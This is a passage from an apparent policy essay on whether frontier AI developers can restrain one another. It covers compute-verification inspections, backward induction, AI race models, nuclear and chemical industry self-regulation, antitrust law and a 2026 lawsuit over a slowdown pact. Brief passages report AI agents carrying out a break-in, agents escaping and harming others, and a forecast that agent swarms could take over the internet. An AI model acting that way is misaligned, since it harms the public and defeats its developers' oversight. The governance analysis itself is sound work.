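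2. The developer keeps the data, the code and saved versions of the model from each stage of the run.
3. An inspector checks that the saved versions match the fingerprints, picks some stages at random and repeats them to see whether the training really leads from one version to the next.

The inspector can check a random sample of stages instead of repeating the whole run. If a developer had faked 5 per cent of the stages, checking 60 would expose at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The inspector could work inside the company, and rivals would receive only the result.

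A developer could still train on chips that the inspector didn't know about. The method therefore depends on a reliable record of who owns the most advanced chips, which is easier to keep while only a few companies make them. The inspector also has to allow for small differences without leaving room for cheating, because repeating a stage of training never gives exactly the same numbers.

A more basic difficulty is that a limit on training compute might not limit progress. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so the company could have kept to such a limit and still sped up. Hashim and colleagues also mention capping the share of its computing power that a company uses for research and development. This would come closer to the cause, because AI agents need chips to do research. But an inspector would have to tell research apart from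 ordinary business, and the same model might be writing code for a customer on one chip and for the company's own researchers on the next.

Measuring results would avoid this difficulty. In November OpenAI released data on how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. If other companies did the same, rivals could compare their progress without knowing each other's methods. Someone independent would still have to run the test on unreleased models and check that each company had handed over its best one.

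## High stakes and the last round

Even perfect inspection would do little for an agreement if nobody could respond to a breach. Ranchers, diamond dealers and cotton merchants could usually respond in later dealings. AI developers may not be able to, because one company might gain so much from a single advance that its rivals would never get the chance.

### How restraint unravels from the end

Suppose two companies play a prisoner's dilemma for exactly ten rounds, and both know this. In the tenth round neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand rounds. It also implies that purely selfish students in the Zurich experiment would have contributed nothing.

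In experiments, people often cooperate for at least part of such a game. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain why selfish players might cooperate. In their model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat. If the other is really a calculating player, a single unprovoked defection would reveal this, and both would then defect for the rest of the game. The calculating player therefore imitates tit for tat until near the end, and the partner has good reason to cooperate too.

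Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance that a player is playing tit for tat, but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a 10 per cent chance of tit for tat, the calculating player keeps imitating it as long as more than 62 rounds remain. With a 1 per cent chance, the threshold is 602 rounds. These limits are conservative, so cooperation could last longer, but the proof does not guarantee any cooperation when only twenty rounds remain.

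In another version, each player thinks the other might really prefer mutual cooperation. Cooperation can then last until near the end, but only if each player also expects the other to start by cooperating. This version is closer to the position of AI developers whose leaders say they would all like to slow down.

Doubt about when the game will end can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a slight gap in the players' shared knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Companies seldom know which of their dealings will be the last, so backward induction alone is not a strong reason to expect their agreements to fail.

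### A prize larger than the future

An uncertain end doesn't help if the expected future is worth too little. Under Wolitzky's condition, a breach is worthwhile when the one-off gain is larger than δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ), which is what the lost cooperation is worth today. With *R* − *P* equal to 2, that is 18 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 3 at 0.6. A breach that gains 10 is therefore worthwhile at 0.6 but not at 0.9, while one that gains 20 is worthwhile at both. An order that has worked for years can break down because the gain from a breach has grown or because the members expect less of a future together.

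This calculation assumes that the others can still punish the defector. To put the Foole's stronger case in numbers, suppose a breach has a chance *q* of giving the defector a lasting lead worth 10 in every later round, and otherwise leaves it with the usual 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14 + 81*q*, so defecting is worth more once *q* is above about 20 per cent. Greater patience can raise that threshold to only 22 per cent at most, because a patient company also values a lasting lead more.

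### Could automated research end the game?

The most plausible source of such a lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and METR's later estimate of Anthropic's pace supports his claim. Hashim and colleagues consider OpenAI's own evidence less alarming. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Hashim and colleagues also quote Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and sees about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

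Fast progress does not by itself create a lasting lead. If two developers follow the same path three months apart, the second reaches every point three months after the first. But as research speeds up, those three months contain more progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the halfway point comes only after about 15. A rival three months behind would be only about halfway when the leader finished.

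The leader would still have to use those three months to make its position permanent, perhaps by sabotaging rivals' systems or taking control of the chip supply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the possibility of a decisive advantage as a key issue, and warns that worry about it could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Worry could have that effect even if no such advantage existed.

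There are good reasons to doubt that one developer could keep everyone else out. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that several developers might reach advanced AI at about the same time, or that spying and independent discovery might spread it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered the case for a definite finishing line speculative and thought companies might keep competing to stay ahead. Since then, the evidence for rapid progress has become much stronger, but no developer has shown that it can stop a close rival from catching up.

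Short leads reduce the gain from cheating, but they also keep the race close. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close competitors, because a small breach can change who is in front. They also warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played only once, even if no company makes a sudden leap.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a one-time race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

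Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters more than willingness to take risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster, depending on whose capabilities the teams know:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | They know nobody's | They know only their own | They know everyone's |
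|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The last row is a partial exception, because when enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

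This result doesn't necessarily count against letting evaluators into AI companies. The teams in the model learn who is ahead, whereas evaluators who reported only whether each company had kept to an agreement would reveal much less about its position in the race. The teams also play only once, so they can't reward or punish anyone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that position in the race affects behaviour. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, which the one-off model leaves out.

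Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can see or guess when the other has stopped. Advancing the technology raises each firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both can rationally race forever, which makes disaster certain.

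Doubt about the other side can also undermine restraint, whereas in the 1982 model a small chance of facing a committed cooperator sustains it. Here, the firms fear a rival that will never stop, and if that fear is strong enough, they always race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

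Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competing for a prize. In the model, three labs choose how much computing power to spend on research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule that is best for the three together, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If the labs no longer competed for a prize, more than 90 per cent of this difference in risk would disappear, even though each would still ignore the harm it might do to the others.

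These figures partly reflect the model's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the speed in that scenario. When the assumed risk at full speed is 25 per cent, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap. The model is therefore better evidence of how strong the pull of a prize would have to be to produce such a race than of how strong it is.

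In the same model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Some Anthropic employees asked in November whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on, according to a *New York Times* article that Hashim and colleagues quote. Amodei rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself without harming itself. The six-week pretraining delay he announced later that month fits that description.

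### Sharing the risk

A developer that causes a catastrophe may suffer along with everyone else, whereas someone who cheats an honest diamond dealer doesn't risk their own life. Askell and colleagues list this "shared downside" among five factors that make cooperation more likely. If the downside is large enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead even rival countries to accept a moratorium. In its model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A simplified version shows how much depends on *W*. Suppose there are two equal rivals, a lone racer always wins, and any race carries a 15 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0 to both:

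| | Small advantage (*W* = 0.2) | Complete advantage (*W* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Race while the other holds back | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both race | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Hold back while the other races | 0.68 | 0 |

With the small advantage, each developer prefers to hold back if the other does, so they are in an assurance game, but with the complete advantage each prefers to race whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is stable only if the risk of disaster is greater than half of *W*. If winning means everything, a developer would therefore have to think that racing was more likely than not to end in disaster before it preferred to hold back.

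Developers also have to agree about the danger. At a *W* of 0.2, a company that put the risk at 5 per cent would race, and a rival that put it at 15 per cent would then race too. A company may even think that winning reduces the risk, because it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar difficulty, in which the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable if the winner takes everything, even though a catastrophe would hurt both companies.

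In January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers are what one would expect in an assurance game, although neither man had to give anything up to say this.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that greater danger can make restraint easier. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

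(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Between 0.5 and 1, restraint and racing are both stable. Above 1, restraint is still stable, but racing regardless of what the other firm does is not. If progress stays hidden until a firm deploys its model, a long delay can prevent restraint at intermediate levels of risk, but not at the highest.

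This model is a serious reply to the claim that high stakes must destroy informal order. But neither firm in it can put the other out of the race or become immune to the disaster. The model therefore gives reason to expect restraint between rivals who share a danger, but it doesn't show that restraint would last if one rival could gain a decisive lead.

### Helping the leader and sharing the gains

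Developers could also change what happens to the loser. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If rivals believed such a promise, the leader would have less reason to cut corners near the end, when the temptation is greatest. But the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success. It also didn't specify what OpenAI's investors and staff would get for giving up the race. With several companies only months apart, each could claim that the others should help it.

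The promise has since become less prominent. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026), although the original charter seems to have remained in place (Willison, 2026). In its November statement, OpenAI praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. This is a reasonable objection to having every developer join the leader, but it also suits a company that might have to stop competing.

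Sharing the gains might be easier than choosing a leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent when μ is 2. Rivals could do this by owning part of each other's companies or agreeing to divide future profits. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. Real companies would probably publish late and withhold some results, and their findings would also help foreign rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests more limited steps, such as pooling computing power for safety work.

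### When one failure is too many

Shasta County's norms survived many failures because a stray cow did little damage and the neighbours could settle the matter later. After a large enough AI catastrophe, there might be nobody left to punish the offender or learn from the mistake.

Low rates of failure can still add up. If each of four developers had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 33 per cent. Keeping that ten-year chance below 1 per cent would require each developer to reduce its risk to about 1 in 4,000 a year. With a single controller at the same 1 per cent a year, the ten-year chance would be about 10 per cent. The controller would have no rival to race against, but it would also lose the chance that a rival would notice its mistakes.

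However, a breach of an agreement need not cause a catastrophe. Developers could set their limits well below the level they consider dangerous, so that the first company to exceed them would lose trust without putting everyone at risk. Like the ranchers, developers could then discover and punish breaches that were still survivable, but they would need a fairly good idea of where the danger begins.

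The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was a survivable failure, and it led OpenAI to slow down. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. By that estimate, developers can expect to learn from such failures without damage on that scale only until some time in 2027.

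## State law and force behind private order

After a survivable failure, someone has to make the careless company change. In the historical cases, group members mostly did this themselves, but they could often turn to the state. Neighbours in Shasta County settled nearly all their cattle disputes without a court, but they needed a public official to get Frank Ellis to build his fence. Dealers who won an award at the Diamond Dealers Club could turn it into a court judgment, and merchants at the Champagne fairs sued one another in the counts' courts. Whalers and the early cotton traders managed with much less help from the state. These cases suggest that a close-knit group can handle most ordinary disputes alone, but tends to need outside force against members who are bankrupt, about to leave or too powerful to care what the others think.

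State force can also make a group's own sanctions more effective. Suppose the players use permanent retaliation, and a regulator fines a defector an amount *F*. Cheating then brings in *T* − *F* instead of *T*, so cooperation requires

δ ≥ (*T* − *F* − *R*)/(*T* − *F* − *P*).

With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3 and 1), a fine of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33, even though it takes away only half of what a cheat gains in the first round. If *T* were 50, the same fine would lower the threshold only from 0.959 to 0.958.

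### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, relying largely on interviews with people in the industry. The title refers to their belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin the business for all of them.

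An INPO team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, spends about two weeks watching people work at a plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president announced each plant's grade in front of all the companies' chief executives. A bad grade could be expensive as well as embarrassing, because the industry's mutual insurer took the grades into account.

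A typical reactor shut itself down in an emergency about seven times in 1980 and fewer than two times a year in the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this drop INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there was no outside group for comparison, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after the accident.

The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, better shows how much peer pressure could do. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its management needed to change from the top, and the chief executive stepped down the following year. Like Ellis, the company ignored its peers until a public authority intervened. INPO's detailed knowledge of the plant then helped bring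 about more thorough reform than a shutdown alone might have.

AI developers are also hostages of each other to some extent, since a disaster at one could turn the public against them all. But the nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an operator lost no customers by helping another fix a fault. The utilities also needed a federal licence to run a reactor, whereas developers don't need one to train a frontier model, so American regulators have no licence to withdraw.

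### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to principles and codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the early years the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

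In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced pollution. They used federal data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

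Companies chose whether to join, so something else about them might explain the difference. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar plants outside Responsible Care and found that toxicity-weighted air pollution was about 16 per cent higher at members' plants. But in a companion study they found that the programme cut the rate of accidents by about 69 per cent.

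The split may arise because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its staff, while people living nearby bear much of the harm from routine pollution. Similarly, a voluntary code might persuade AI developers to protect their models from theft but might do little about dangers that fall mainly on other people. The association later made members hire independent certifiers.

The contrast between the two programmes fits the idea that self-regulation needs sanctions. But two industries are too few to prove it, and these two differed in many other ways, including the number of companies and how closely the government already watched them.

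### Agreements the law may punish

The state can support private order, but it can also forbid the agreements and punishments that such order depends on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means that courts will not consider the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

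A group can also break the law by jointly punishing a cheat. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers tried to stop manufacturers from copying its members' designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The guild had its own inspectors, tribunals and fines. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order to end the boycott, objecting that the guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts. The Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was unlawful too. It treated much of what scholars admire in the diamond and cotton trades as part of the offence.

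An agreement among competitors to shun a cheat looks like an illegal boycott under antitrust law. In *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* (2009), Richman, who studied the diamond dealers, argues that such agreements can support valuable trade that courts can't protect, so courts should not presume them illegal if the purpose of antitrust law is economic efficiency. The law had already moved some way in this direction in 1985, when the Supreme Court ruled on a stationery cooperative that had expelled a member. The Court said that expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed.

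That condition is a problem for AI companies. If the largest cloud companies agreed to stop renting computing power to any developer that broke a limit on training, that would be one of the few private penalties strong enough to matter, but its strength would probably also make it one of the hardest to defend in court. Richman's argument also supports a boycott to enforce a pause less strongly than it supports the diamond dealers' boycotts, because theirs protected honest trade and this one would protect an agreement to produce less.

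### May AI developers agree to pause?

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The companies could set this up in at least three ways:

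| Arrangement | Legal risk | What a rival could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Very little |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate | The auditor's decisions |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with one another | High | A definite promise |

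The middle arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work but would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement existed.

Companies might reply that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. But a company could face years of litigation before finding out,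 so its lawyers may well advise against signing anything.

Antitrust law allows a norm that nobody has agreed to. If one company slows down and another notices and does the same, neither breaks the law as long as each decided independently. The law therefore pushes developers towards tacit understandings. These worked well enough for whalers, but they are a poor way to control training runs, which are hard to observe.

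### Buist v. Anthropic

The September endorsements soon led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

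Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint uses no leaked documents or confidential witnesses and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They read Amodei's call for a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

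Lehane's remark is probably more useful to the plaintiffs than the endorsements are, because working together privately for several weeks sounds more like an agreement. Still, talking about safety standards isn't illegal in itself. The September norm was difficult to enforce because it was vague, and that vagueness may now help the companies in court, since it is hard to show what they agreed to or how it harmed any subscriber.

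The plaintiffs want treble damages (three times their losses) and a court order against the slowdown. If, hypothetically, ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $120 million and the award would be $360 million. Under antitrust law, the plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one defendant. A company considering joining a pacing agreement would have to take this potential liability into account.

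The case is at an early stage. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reported on 3 October that no court had certified a class, a step that would let the four sue on behalf of other subscribers. No ruling on whether the alleged agreement was illegal appears to have been reported since then.

### The request for an exemption

Congress could remove the difficulty by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. According to the complaint in Buist, no exemption was in force by September.

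The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Another senior American official was more open, and said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

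The administration's earlier praise for competition in the industry helps explain the suspicion. In March, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council called it a blessing to have at least five frontier laboratories whose models kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A slowdown would deliberately reduce this rivalry.

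Companies can do a fair amount of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate over an exemption suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse but still offer a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

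Federal law already has several tools that developers might use, none of them a perfect fit:

- The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.
- Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint research ventures that notify the government face single instead of treble damages, and courts must judge them by the rule of reason. This would help companies that pooled safety research, but the act generally excludes agreements to restrict members' other research.
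- The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would have to decide that slowing AI served that purpose, and would supervise the agreement.

Felstead also suggests that antitrust agencies publish guidance on which kinds of pause they would judge by the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in Buist are not against companies asking the government to regulate AI. The safest legal course for developers seeking the most ambitious kind of restraint, a joint pause, is therefore to ask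 the government to require it.

### The Accord and the state laws

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to a statute. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

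The Accord makes it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether it has an auditor. But it probably doesn't protect a wider agreement on pace from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, and held that they would have had no immunity even if federal officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it.

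Three states have gone further and passed laws. The Paypers, a trade publication, describes the requirements in California and New York in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the audits in Illinois in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

| State | In force from | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days |
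| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. They mostly help outsiders find out what developers are doing, which can strengthen private sanctions as well as public ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI's pause over Astra in August therefore looks a little less voluntary, because the company was following its framework when ignoring it could have been illegal. But the fine is too small to explain why a company with billions of dollars in revenue would hold up its largest training run. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as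 long as it publishes the change and gives its reasons.

Companies may worry more about what the government could do next. In May 2026, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with a White House effort on AI security. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) explains that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". A month later, *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) described an administration that opposed regulation but kept intervening case by case without clear rules. A company that can't tell what will provoke the government has reason to be generally agreeable, but that uncertainty doesn't help it decide which limits to keep.

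Voluntary conduct under this kind of pressure counts as informal order only to the extent that the companies would punish a breach themselves. By that standard the Accord is mostly order in the shadow of the law, since the companies made their promises to a president who could cause them trouble. It is therefore weak evidence that rivals can restrain one another unaided. Still, a government that has set no limit on pace, and has no authority over developers in China, falls far short of Hobbes's sovereign. INPO worked between the extremes of unaided rivals and a sovereign, with peers doing most of the inspecting and a regulator ready to close a plant. American AI developers now have the beginnings of similar inspections, but the threat behind them is much vaguer.

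## Whether developers' norms would serve the public or only insiders

AI developers could restrain one another and still leave everyone else worse off. Ellickson expects close-knit groups to maximise their members' total wealth without counting losses to outsiders. Members have little reason to consider those losses, because outsiders have no favours to withhold from them.

At the end of his whaling article, Ellickson warns that norms can enrich a group while impoverishing outsiders by more. He suggests that even the depletion of the whales may have suited New England's whalers. They had reason to fear new competitors from Japan or the southern United States, so catching whales quickly may have earned them more than leaving some for later. An AI developer reasons similarly when it speeds up because less careful companies might enter the industry.

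### Eric Posner's criticism

Some scholars doubt that the norms of close-knit groups serve even their own members well. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, argues that under many plausible conditions these norms leave members with less than they could gain by working together. He blames gaps in information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition. AI developers could have all three problems. A company may not know how dangerous a rival's unreleased model is, or may exaggerate its own caution to get better terms. Researchers who learned at university to publish freely may keep doing so after it has become unwise.

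Posner says a norm grows out of many people's more or less spontaneous approval and disapproval. Such a rule is hard to change on purpose, but everyone it affects helps to make it. A few legislators can change a statute much more easily, and the people it affects have less say. By this comparison, four companies agreeing on the pace of AI would be more like a small legislature than a village, because they could revise their rules quickly. But the public could not vote them out, as it can legislators.

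Defenders of norms can reply that the law may be no better. McAdams and Rasmusen's *Norms in Law and Economics* (2005) points out that inefficient norms don't prove that laws would be efficient, just as a market failure doesn't prove that regulation would work. Posner himself gives a common argument for why statutes are often bad. Suppose a law would transfer $1 from each of 300 million people to five companies. Each company would gain $60 million and could afford to lobby hard for the law, while hardly anyone would fight it to save $1. But Posner replies that bad statutes aren't evidence of good norms either. Both points can be true, so a general preference for norms or for law settles very little about AI.

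The legal scholar David Charny is also suspicious of formal trade associations. His *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order* (1996) discusses the American grain trade, whose association writes rules and arbitrates disputes much as the cotton associations do. He calls such bodies an "almost formulaic situation" for producing norms that favour a well-organised few. But he also gives a reason their rules might be fair. A trader who sometimes buys and sometimes sells doesn't know which side of the next dispute he will be on, so he has reason to want a rule that is good for both sides.

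This argument works fairly well between AI developers, since any of them might be harmed by another's escaped agent or have one of its own escape and harm others. It doesn't extend to the public, because a developer will never change places with a translator who has lost work to its models.

### What else the companies could enforce

The conditions that help companies enforce a limit on training would also help them fix prices. Either way, they need to know one another, notice and punish breaches, and keep outsiders from undercutting the agreement. If they punish breaches with permanent retaliation, how much they must value future payoffs to keep cooperating doesn't depend on whether those payoffs come from greater safety or from overcharging customers.

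McAdams and Rasmusen mention a case in which a professional norm kept prices up as a cartel would. In the early 1970s a couple named Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia and needed a lawyer to check the title. The first lawyer quoted the minimum fee on the county bar association's list, so they wrote to 36 others. Nineteen replied, and none offered to charge less. The state bar had never disciplined a lawyer for undercutting the list, but it had stated in published opinions that ignoring the list was unethical. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the arrangement was illegal price fixing.

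Silicon Valley executives have enforced a norm too. In the 2000s, Apple, Google and several other companies agreed not to approach one another's employees with job offers. Emails from a later lawsuit show that in 2007 Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, about a recruiter who had contacted an Apple engineer. Google's head of recruiting replied that the recruiter would be fired within the hour. The Justice Department stopped these agreements in 2010. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle claims on behalf of about 64,000 employees.

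The episode is better evidence that rival technology companies can police one another than anything AI developers have done since 2023. The rule was clear, the injured company could learn of a breach from its own staff, and punishment was quick, but the companies were using the rule against their employees.

### Who would gain from each norm

Developers might adopt several kinds of norm, and the public's interests are closer to theirs in some cases than in others:

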